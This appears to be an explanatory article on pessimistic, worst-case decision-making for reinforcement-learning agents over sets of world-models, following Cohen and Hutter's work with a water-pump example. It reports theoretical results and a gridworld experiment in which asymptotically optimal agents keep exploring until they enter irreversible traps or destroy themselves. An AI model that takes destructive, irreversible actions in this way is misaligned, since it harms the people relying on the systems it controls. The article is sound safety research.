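# Pessimistic decision-making over sets of world-models and its guarantees against unprecedented events

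## Why unprecedented events defeat ordinary learning

Pessimistic decision-making over sets of world-models is a way to design an agent that must act before it knows how its world works. The agent keeps a set of descriptions of the world that are plausible given its evidence, finds the worst result each available plan could have across that set, and takes the plan whose worst result is best. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under stated assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has defined the event for it.

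The design belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. With most methods in that field, an agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. This works when the agent can recover from the mistake, but much less well when it can make the mistake only once, because it learns too late to avoid it.

### Actions, rewards and beliefs

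At each timestep the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action or assign a probability to each possible action. A world-model is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken.

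As a running example, suppose an agent controls a town's water pump. It has two actions, *normal* and *boost*, and its reward is the share of demand the pump meets. The example omits observations because they add nothing here. The agent starts with three world-models and gives each a prior weight, the probability that that model is true.

| World-model | *Normal* pays | *Boost* pays | Prior weight | Weight after three *normal* steps that paid 0.5 |
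|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Weak pipe | 0.5, or 0 once the pipe has burst | 0, and the pipe bursts for good | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Worn pump | 0.5 or 0 with equal chance | 0.5 or 0 with equal chance | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The worn-pump model assigned three good steps in a row a probability of one in eight, so it loses most of its weight. The sound-pipe and weak-pipe models both assigned those steps probability 1, so their weights stay in the ratio 5 to 3, as they would after a million normal steps.

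To compare plans, the agent needs a single number for a stream of future rewards. Cohen and Hutter use the expected discounted reward,

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. Pressing *normal* forever has value 0.5 if the pipe is sound or weak, and 0.25 if the pump is worn. Pressing *boost* forever has value 1, 0 or 0.25 respectively. With the updated weights, *normal* averages about 0.49 and *boost* about 0.61. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore presses *boost*, even though by its own estimate there is a 36% chance that this ends the town's water supply.

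### Events, rare and unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that end in an action. The event happens when the current history, including the action just taken, belongs to the set. "The agent presses *boost*" is an event, and so is "the agent presses *boost* after ten days of frost", provided the history records the weather. A catastrophe is also an event, consisting of the histories whose latest action causes it.

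The set can exist without anyone being able to write it down. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the point with a human judge. Imagine showing you the agent's record at a terminal and asking whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The records to which you would answer yes, with a probability above 90%, form a perfectly definite set, although you could not list its members or state the rule you were applying. (The events in that paper are sets of infinite histories, which is a broader notion, but the point carries over.)

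An unprecedented event is one that has not yet happened in the agent's history, however probable it is. A rare event may have happened already. A pump that fails one day in a thousand leaves a few failures in ten years of logs, so a learner can estimate their frequency and cost. The burst pipe has no entries in the log, yet it may be certain to follow the next press of *boost*. An agent can gather data about rare events by waiting, but it gets no data about the effect of an untried action until somebody tries it.

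An unprecedented event, as defined here, need not be bad. If events are described in enough detail, almost all of them are unprecedented, including the agent's 4,017th press of *normal*. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee therefore applies to one event at a time, and how pessimistic the agent has to be depends on the event.

An obvious precaution is to let the agent do only what has already proved safe. In the simple version that Cohen and Hutter describe, the agent watches a trusted demonstrator and, in each state, takes only actions that the demonstrator took in that state. (A "state" here is a summary of the situation that contains everything relevant to what comes next.) This may be enough in a small world with a fixed list of states, but it fails in two ways in a larger one.

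States may never recur. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation partner never returns to an earlier state. An agent that waits for an exact match then has no permitted actions. To use its experience, it has to decide which situations are similar enough, and this requires the kind of judgement about how the world works that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes this judgement explicit by assuming a distance between states, with knowledge transferring less reliably as the distance grows. This is an additional assumption, though a reasonable one in many applications.

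The world may also change. Even if *boost* was safe in July, it may burst a cold pipe in January. The record of the demonstrator using it safely in July is still accurate, but it no longer justifies using *boost* in January.

Planning for errors in the model does not automatically help either. Earlier robust planning methods use the worst case within a margin of error around estimated transition probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that this assumes reasonable estimates everywhere. Getting those estimates requires exploration, including visits to the failure states that the plan is supposed to avoid.

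### Traps, and why no learner can promise low regret

A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can get. The burst pipe is a trap if nobody will ever repair it.

The standard measure of a learner is regret, which is the total reward that the best policy for the true world would have collected minus the total that the agent collected. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee this when traps are possible. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which world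 it is in has no basis for choosing its first action.

In the pump example, the two worlds differ only in what *boost* does. Let the agent run for T steps, and let τ be the step at which it first presses *boost*, with τ = T + 1 if it never does. Before step τ, the sound-pipe and weak-pipe worlds produce identical histories, so for any learning algorithm, τ has the same probability distribution in both worlds.

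- If the pipe is sound, each step before τ pays 0.5 where *boost* would have paid 1. Regret is at least 0.5(τ − 1).
- If the pipe is weak, each step from τ onwards pays 0 where *normal* would have paid 0.5. Regret is 0.5(T − τ + 1).

These add up to at least T/2, so expected regret is at least T/4 in one of the two worlds and grows in proportion to T. A cleverer algorithm or a longer wait only moves the loss from one world to the other. An algorithm can still do well in the world it actually faces if it makes a lucky or well-informed guess, but no algorithm can guarantee expected regret below T/4 in both worlds.

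Plaut and colleagues call the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem and group the ways around it into three kinds: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or letting it ask for help. The first is by far the most common. It can mean that the environment resets after each episode, or that the agent can reach any state from any other. The problem also arises in settings without states. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) allows unbounded negative rewards, so that a single action can do irreparable harm, and proves two impossibility results about how much caution is necessary and how far it can help.

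These assumptions shape the algorithms people design. Kosoy considers learners designed for low regret across sufficiently general classes of environments, scored in a way that leaves out losses from earlier traps. Kosoy points out that these learners eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they sometimes explore at random. If the environment resets, the learner loses one episode, but a learner controlling a real pump would destroy the pump.

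### What eventual optimality demands

Since low regret is out of reach, one could ask for less. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, propose that an agent should eventually act as well as possible from wherever it then is. Write $V^*$ for the value of the best policy in the true world and $V^\pi$ for the value of the agent's policy, both measured from the agent's current history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

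$$V^* - V^\pi \to 0$$

with probability 1, in every world of the class under consideration. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which leaves room for serious errors as long as they make up a vanishing fraction of its life. Take a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays out two thirds of the time and the other one third. The strong version requires the probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1. The weak version requires only that the fraction of pulls on the better arm approach 1.

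An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies this standard trivially, because the best policy from inside the trap does no better, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge. The standard is still hard to meet because the class contains every computable world. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable worlds when the discounting is computable. Cohen and colleagues showed in the 2019 paper that an agent with some randomness can do it, even when the worlds are random, provided that its planning horizon stays bounded. Their agent explores with a probability that shrinks towards zero, but it never stops exploring altogether.

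The 2020 paper on curiosity shows what this persistence leads to under what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the true world the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive maximal rewards infinitely often, so long as they do not fill nearly all of the future it cares about. The sound-pipe world violates the assumption because *boost* gives a reward of 1 forever, but it would satisfy the assumption if the reward were 0.9. Without a condition like this, an agent could settle into near-perfect reward and have no reason to try anything else.

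Given the No Heaven Assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of every finite length infinitely often, from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent completes one such plan from a recurring situation only nine times. Consider a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent completes the plan a tenth time, after which every reward is 1 forever. This world is computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. It also fits everything the agent will ever see, because the tenth completion never comes. In this world the agent repeatedly passes up the chance to reach a value of 1, while the assumption keeps its actual value below 1. The gap between these values never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number in place of nine.

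An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. An agent that tries everything runs that plan again and again. The chance that the event has still not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. If ε is 1%, that chance is under 0.7% after 500 attempts. So for this agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The corresponding result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is that the event either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency.

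The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent is destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost a great deal of capacity. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program. "Inaccessible" is clearly the weaker half of the result, since it also covers an agent whose surroundings have become safe. The theorem also gives no date by which anything must happen. It seems hard to deny, though, that the pressure to try everything comes from demanding eventual optimality in *every* computable world, including worlds where doing something dangerous a tenth time leads to paradise.

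Cohen and colleagues also ran three asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 runs, these agents explored until they fell into the traps. The grid is small and unusually dangerous, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests how often real systems would fail this way.

Giving up on eventual optimality is therefore no great loss, and an agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs may do so anyway. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, with a prior probability of one half that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent assigns probability 102/103 to the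 date never coming, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so it stops exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues rightly consider this behaviour reasonable, but it protects the agent only when the odds favour caution. In the pump example the odds favour *boost*, so an agent that maximizes expected reward risks the pipe.

Cohen and Hutter propose instead that the agent judge each plan by its worst case over the world-models that remain plausible, so that a good average cannot outweigh a plausible disaster. Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so a mentor explores for it by sometimes choosing the action. The mentor may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

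## Which world-models count as plausible

An agent that plans for the worst case has to decide which world-models to consider. If it considers every model with any prior weight, and the model class is large, then for each available action some model will predict disaster, and the agent may have no reason to prefer one plan to another. If it considers only the most probable model, it presses *boost* and risks the weak pipe. The plausible set lies between these extremes, and the agent rebuilds it from the posterior weights at every timestep.

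### Adding models until they exceed β

Cohen and Hutter control the set with one number, the pessimism level β, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight, breaking ties arbitrarily. It then adds them to the set from the top and stops as soon as their total weight exceeds β. If $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ are the ranked posterior weights, the agent keeps the first $k$ models, where

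$$k = \min\{\,n : w_1 + \dots + w_n > \beta\,\}.$$

Suppose four models have posterior weights 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and β is 0.95. The agent keeps the first two models, because their weights total 0.96 and the first alone does not exceed β. If β is 0.99, it keeps all four, because the first three total exactly 0.99 and the total must exceed β. The set is finite even if the model class is infinite, because the weights sum to 1 and so finitely many models are enough to exceed any β below 1.

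The set always includes every model whose posterior weight is at least 1 − β. If the agent left one out, the models in the set could have a total weight of at most β, but the agent keeps adding models until the total is strictly greater than β. With β = 0.95, for example, the set includes every model with a weight of 0.05 or more. It may or may not include a lighter model, depending on the total weight of the models ranked above it.

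The same argument works for groups of models. If a group holds at least 1 − β of the weight in total, at least one of its models is in the set. This is useful because a large class tends to contain many models that differ only in trivial ways, so a hypothesis can have a lot of support even though no single version has much weight.

A model whose weight is below 1 − β can drop out even while its weight is rising. In the pump example with β = 0.6, the agent starts by keeping the sound-pipe and weak-pipe models, which total 0.80. After three *normal* steps that paid 0.5, the sound-pipe model has a weight of 0.606, which exceeds β on its own. The weak-pipe model therefore drops out, although its weight has risen from 0.30 to 0.36 and it has predicted everything as well as the sound-pipe model. The evidence counted only against the worn-pump model, but that was enough to raise the sound-pipe model's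 weight above β. An agent that is "60% pessimistic" can thus ignore a 36% chance of ruin. With β at 0.625 or above, the weak-pipe model would stay in for as long as *normal* keeps paying 0.5, because the sound-pipe model's weight approaches 0.625 without reaching it.

The agent can find the top-ranked models without examining all of the infinitely many candidates. Before rescaling, a model's weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the history, so it cannot exceed the prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines the models in descending order of prior weight. Once an examined model's unscaled weight exceeds the prior weight of the next unexamined model, it must outrank every unexamined model. The total prior weight of the unexamined models also limits the error in the rescaling. The algorithm stops when these limits determine which models the agent needs to pass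 β. The agent can therefore find the set in principle, but it may have to examine an astronomical number of models.

### Comparing each model with those above it

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a different rule for an agent that imitates a demonstrator. Their models describe the demonstrator's behaviour instead of the world, but the rule works on any ranked list of posterior weights. It keeps the $n$th model if

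$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n),$$

so a model needs at least a share α of the total weight of the models ranked at or above it. A smaller α lets more models in. Here is the earlier posterior under both rules.

| Posterior weight | Running total | Weight as a share of running total | β = 0.95 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.000 | kept | kept |
| 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.063 | kept | kept |
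| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.030 | dropped | kept |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | dropped | dropped |

The weights never rise as the agent goes down the list, and the running total grows, so each model's share is smaller than the one before. The agent can stop at the first model that fails, because every later model would fail too.

The running total never exceeds 1, so any model with a weight of at least α passes. In this respect, α corresponds to 1 − β. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, both rules admit every model with a weight of 0.05 or more. With these values, the α rule is stricter and never keeps a model that the β rule drops. If the $n$th model passes the α test, the models ranked above it hold at most 95% of the running total, so their combined weight does not exceed β and the β rule adds the $n$th model as well.

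The rules can keep very different numbers of models. If a thousand models each have a posterior weight of 0.001, the agent keeps 951 of them with β = 0.95. With α = 0.05 it keeps 20, because the $n$th model has exactly 1/n of the combined weight of the first $n$. In general, the $n$th model is the lightest of the first $n$, so its share is at most 1/n. The α rule therefore never keeps more than 1/α models, while the β rule has no such cap.

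A short list is easier to plan against, but the 20 models in this example represent only 2% of the agent's beliefs. The α rule also lacks the protection for groups. If the hypothesis with weight 0.06 in the table is split into ten nearly identical versions with weight 0.006 each, an agent with α = 0.02 keeps only the models at 0.90 and 0.03, so its planning ignores a hypothesis that had 6% of the weight. With β = 0.95, it keeps the models at 0.90, 0.03 and 0.01, plus two of the ten versions to bring the total above 0.95. A designer who expects the same danger to appear in many variants therefore has some reason to prefer the β rule or a much smaller α.

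Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, adopt the α rule to estimate whether an action would do harm. In their experiment, the system rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and let through many fatal ones. They warn that approximating the set of world-models the rule selects is much harder than approximating the posterior.

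### Older thresholds from decision theory

Filtering a set of probabilities and then planning for the worst of them is an old idea. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*, describe Miss Julie, who can bet on several tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects an even contest, but she knows nothing about either player in another. If pressed, she would give each player a probability of one half in both matches, but in the second she has no better grounds for one half than for many other numbers.

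Gärdenfors and Sahlin give each probability distribution a score, its epistemic reliability, which measures how well the available information supports it. The decision-maker drops every distribution below a chosen level of reliability and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under the rest. Lowering the reliability cutoff brings in more distributions and makes the decision-maker more cautious. Raising it means accepting more risk that one of the excluded distributions is right.

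Reliability in this sense is a judgement about information, and no formula can derive it from a prior. One could use posterior weight as the score, but a fixed cut-off would then exclude every model when the weight is spread too thinly. A minimum of 0.05 keeps two models in the table above but none of a thousand equally weighted models. The β and α rules avoid this problem because whether a model is included depends on the weights ranked above it.

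Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, filter theories by how well they fit the data. Their decision-maker starts with a set of theories, each of which combines a prior over some unknown quantity with an account of how that quantity produces the data. The decision-maker keeps a theory if the probability it gave to the data is at least a fixed fraction, which the decision-maker chooses, of the probability under the best-fitting theory. If the fraction is 1, only the best-fitting theories survive. If it is near 0, almost all survive except those the data flatly contradict. As evidence accumulates, the set can shrink, so the decision-maker can become more confident as well as change its estimates.

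This test judges models by how well they fit the data, and the decision-maker assigns no prior weights to the models themselves. After three *normal* steps that yield a reward, the worn-pump model fits the data one eighth as well as the other two. With the fraction set at 0.1, it survives those three steps but drops out after a fourth. The weak-pipe model survives any number of *normal* steps, even if its prior weight were one in a million, whereas the β rule at 0.95 would then ignore it.

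That may help a cautious agent, but only if somebody chose a sensible set of theories at the start. A class containing every computable world includes one in which the pipe bursts on the 4,017th press of *normal*, and another in which it bursts if the agent fails to press *boost* tomorrow. These models fit the data perfectly so far, so a likelihood threshold keeps them all, and every plan then leads to catastrophe in some model that the data haven't contradicted. Prior weights let the agent treat some of these models as too far-fetched to plan for, but it may then also ignore a real danger with a low prior weight.

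### How rarely the true model drops out

The true model can lose weight through bad luck, when an event it considered unlikely happens. If it loses too much, it leaves the plausible set, and the agent's worst case may be better than reality. Cohen and Hutter bound how often this happens by tracking the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. They assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the model class and has positive prior weight.

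Write $w_t$ for the true model's posterior weight before the next observation and reward, which together are $x$. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the true model gives to $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the average probability across all models, weighted by their posterior weights. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

Since $x$ really does occur with probability $\mu(x)$, this factor cancels when we take the expected value:

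$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_{x:\,\mu(x)>0} \mu(x)\cdot\frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)} = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{x:\,\mu(x)>0}\xi(x) \le \frac{1}{w_t}.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In a supermartingale, the expected next value may also be lower. Cohen and Hutter use "martingale", while the later papers by Cohen and colleagues on imitation and by Bengio and colleagues on harm use "supermartingale". Strictly, "supermartingale" is correct, because other models may give some probability to observations that the true model rules out. The argument below works in either case.

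Both cases occur in the pump example. Suppose the pump is worn, so the true model starts with a weight of 0.2 and an inverse weight of 5. If the first *normal* step yields 0.5, the weight falls to 1/9. If it yields 0, the other two models are refuted and the weight rises to 1. The inverse weight is therefore 9 or 1 with equal chance, which averages to 5 again. If the pipe is sound instead, the true model starts with an inverse weight of 2, and the first *normal* step lowers it to 1.8 with certainty, because the worn-pump model loses weight.

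To turn this into a bound, Cohen and Hutter treat the inverse weight as the price of a share. Buy the share at the start, and sell it if the price ever reaches c times what you paid. The price is never negative, so if the chance of that rise were greater than 1/c, the strategy would make a profit on average. But nobody can make an expected profit on a share whose price never rises in expectation. So

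$$P\left(w_t \text{ ever falls to } \frac{w_0}{c} \text{ or below}\right) \le \frac{1}{c},$$

where $w_0$ is the prior weight. This is an application of Doob's martingale inequality. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01, the chance that its weight ever reaches 0.0001 is at most 1%.

The bound holds over the agent's entire lifetime and under any policy. In the worn-pump case, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls from 0.2 to 0.02 or below is at most 10%. If the agent presses only *normal*, this drop requires four rewarded steps in a row, so the actual chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%.

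Bengio and colleagues note that this bound is tight, so there is little room to improve on it without further assumptions. A simple example nearly reaches it. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 1%, while every other model gives it a probability of 100%. There is then a 1% chance that the observation occurs and the true model's weight drops to 0.000101.

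Since a weight of at least 1 − β guarantees a place in the plausible set, the true model stays there forever with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_0}.$$

For the α rule, the corresponding bound from Cohen and colleagues is 1 − α/w₀. A figure like 95% pessimism can therefore be misleading. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, β = 0.95 gives a lower bound of −4, which guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure of keeping the true model, the agent needs β = 0.9999, and safety against an unprecedented event usually requires a higher β still. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they concede that the designer has to estimate this weight and that they have no general method for doing so.

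One remedy is to let the mentor or demonstrator choose all the actions for a while, then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. How much this helps depends on how quickly the competing models' predictions diverge. Suppose the true model and its 99 competitors each start with a weight of 0.01. If each step refutes one competitor, the true model's weight rises to only about 0.011 after ten steps, whereas if each step eliminates half of the competitors' remaining weight, it rises to about 0.91. Progress is slow in the most dangerous case, where the models differ only about rare or untried situations, because no evidence separates them while the mentor sticks to familiar ones.

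### Agreement about what the agent actually does

The plausible set usually contains other models besides the true one. Bengio and colleagues show that the true model's posterior weight tends to 1 if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two models are identical. An agent's observations don't meet the first condition, because they depend on its own actions and on everything that came before. In the pump example, pressing *normal* never gives the agent evidence to distinguish the sound-pipe model from the weak-pipe one.

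Cohen and Hutter prove in their Merging of Top Opinions lemma that the models in the set nevertheless come to agree. They measure disagreement by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of possible futures, including futures that never end. The distance is 0 when the two models make identical forecasts and 1 when something is certain under one and impossible under the other. By the lemma, for any β between 0 and 1, the largest distance between the true model and any model in the plausible set goes to zero with probability 1.

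The proof uses the fact that each model's posterior weight converges to a limit. By an earlier result of Hutter's, that limit is zero unless the model comes to agree with the truth. These two facts would be enough for a finite class, but in an infinite class, a new wrong model could always join the most heavily weighted models before the previous one lost its weight. The set would then always contain some model that had not yet come to agree with the truth.

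Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits sum to 1, a result they could not find in the literature. Some finite group of models holds all but a small share of the prior weight. To keep regaining a fixed share of the posterior, the remaining models would have to repeatedly predict the data better than the true model by a large factor. The probability that they do so by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. Their prior share can be made arbitrarily small, which makes the required factor arbitrarily large, so the probability that they regain a fixed share of the posterior infinitely often is zero.

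It follows that finitely many models with positive limits eventually make up more than β of the weight. Suppose the limits are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and β is 0.85. Eventually the first two models' weights sum to more than 0.85, so the agent stops there and no longer includes any model whose weight is going to zero. Only finitely many models can still be included, and they all converge to the truth, so the largest distance also goes to zero.

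The lemma gives no date for any of this. For the α rule, Cohen and colleagues do bound the total error, though only for predictions one step ahead. At each step, and for each possible next observation, take the gap between its true probability and the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. Square the gaps and add them up over all observations and all time. The expected total is at most

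$$\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w_0} + 12\right).$$

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues first bound the error of a weighted average of the top $n$ models. They then isolate the $n$th model's predictions by comparing this average with that of the top $n-1$ models. This requires dividing by the $n$th model's share, which is at least α, so the bound on the squared error gains a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. The remaining factor of 1/α comes from the number of models the rule keeps, which is at most 1/α. The total is finite, so the errors must tend to zero, but with $w_0$ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001 the bound is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. It seems fair to treat this as a proof of convergence and not as an estimate of how long learning takes. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

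The lemma concerns predicting a sequence, but an agent's future also depends on its actions. Cohen and Hutter therefore combine each world-model with the policy the agent actually follows, including the steps at which the mentor chooses. Each combination assigns a probability to every possible history, so the lemma applies. The resulting agreement is about what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does.

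This agreement extends to other behaviour only if the agent keeps trying that behaviour. Suppose the agent's policy gives each action at least a fraction c of the probability that some other policy would give it. The models' disagreement about the next k steps under the other policy is then at most $1/c^k$ times their disagreement about the agent's own future, which is a factor of 1,000 when c = 0.1 and k = 3. For fixed c and k, their disagreement about the other policy also goes to zero. But if the agent never takes an action that the other policy might take, c is zero and there is no bound.

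An agent that pressed *boost* with 1% probability at every step would eventually either burst the pipe or find it sound, so its models would come to agree about *boost*. If nobody ever presses *boost*, the distance between the sound-pipe and weak-pipe models is 0 for the agent's own behaviour from the first step, but it remains 1 for a plan that begins with *boost*, however much evidence the agent collects.

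## Choosing the plan with the best worst case

Once the agent has its plausible set, it scores each plan by the lowest expected discounted reward that the plan would earn in any model in the set. This score is the plan's pessimistic value, and the agent picks the plan that makes it as high as possible. Cohen and Hutter write this as

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

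where $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the plausible set, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of following policy π from here on if world-model ν is true. The agent takes only the first action of the winning plan. At the next timestep it solves the problem again with the updated set.

Suppose three world-models remain, and the agent can either repeat a familiar action or switch to a new one.

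| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models values the new action at 0.81 + 0.064 + 0 = 0.874 and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also takes it. Its set contains only the first two models, which together hold 0.98 of the weight, and the new action is worth 0.8 under the worse of the two. With β = 0.99 the set must include all three models, so the new action's pessimistic value drops to 0 and the agent keeps to the familiar action. The decision flips at β = 0.98. Raising β affects the agent's choice only when another model enters the set, but the effect can then be drastic.

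Each plan has its own worst model. In the pump example with β = 0.99, all three models are in the set after three *normal* steps. The worst model for *normal* is the worn pump, under which the plan is worth 0.25, and the worst model for *boost* is the weak pipe, under which the plan is worth 0. The agent presses *normal* because its worst-case value is higher, and it doesn't need to choose a single worst model for both plans.

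The agent is pessimistic about which model is true, but it still averages over luck within each model, so *normal* is worth 0.25 if the pump is worn. Heger (1994) proposed a harsher rule for known environments, which maximizes the worst return that bad luck could produce. Under that rule, *normal* would be worth 0 if the pump is worn. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

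### Maximin before reinforcement learning

Abraham Wald developed the rule for statisticians who must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution produced their data. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), a procedure's risk is its expected loss, which depends on the unknown distribution. The minimax procedure is the one whose largest risk is smallest. With rewards in place of losses, this becomes maximin. Wald treated the problem as a game against Nature and thought minimax reasonable when there is no prior distribution or the statistician does not know it. The pessimistic agent does have a prior, which it uses to decide which models belong in the set. It then ignores those models' weights.

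In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out what a person's preferences must look like for them to follow such a rule. Some of their axioms are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, small changes in an option do not cause jumps in the ranking, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. Two other axioms distinguish their theory.

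- *Certainty independence.* If you prefer one option to another, you still do after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed prize. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any third option, including risky ones.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two options are equally good to you, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The tennis match whose players Miss Julie knows nothing about shows why someone might accept the second axiom. Backing either player could be a terrible bet, but if she tosses a fair coin to choose, she wins with probability one half whoever is stronger. Mixing with other risky options can likewise cancel out some of the uncertainty and change the ranking, which is why certainty independence covers only mixtures with guaranteed prizes.

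Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies their axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions, the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. The agent's finite list of models is not convex, but adding all the mixtures would not change any plan's lowest value, because a plan's value under a mixture is an average of its values under the models.

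The pessimistic agent's choices at any single moment therefore fit the theory. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) builds on this work and points out that it gives no way to choose the set.

### What robust planning has to know already

Research on robust planning addressed where the set comes from. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a list of states and in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) note that the best plan can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which are often poorly estimated. They and Iyengar therefore plan for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities.

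Iyengar builds such sets from data. Suppose that somebody has taken an action n times in a given state, and let $\hat p(s')$ be the fraction of those times that led to state s′. The set contains every distribution p that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \le \frac{q}{2n}.$$

The left side is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from the observed frequencies. The number q comes from a chi-squared distribution and grows with the confidence level the designer wants. More data increases n, which makes the set smaller.

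Suppose a pump's pipe can only be intact or burst. If 100 presses of *boost* produced one burst, which somebody repaired, the 95% set allows burst probabilities up to about 3.5%. If the 100 presses produced no burst, $\hat p$ is 0 for a burst. Any positive burst probability then makes the left side infinite, so the set contains only distributions that rule out a burst, even if the confidence level is raised to 99.99%. A planner using this set would treat a burst as impossible until one had occurred, and only then guard carefully against another.

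A designer can smooth the counts so that unseen outcomes keep some probability. If nobody has ever pressed *boost*, the designer can also allow every distribution over the listed states, and the planner will avoid *boost* if one of those states is bad enough. But someone must already have listed the burst pipe as a state and specified how bad it is. This requirement illustrates Cohen and Hutter's objection that such methods need reasonable estimates everywhere, including in the failure states.

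Simulation is one way to get those estimates without bursting real pipes. Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes surrounds a central model, typically a simulator, with a margin of error and trains the agent in that central model. Simulation helps only if the simulator is accurate enough to include the failure.

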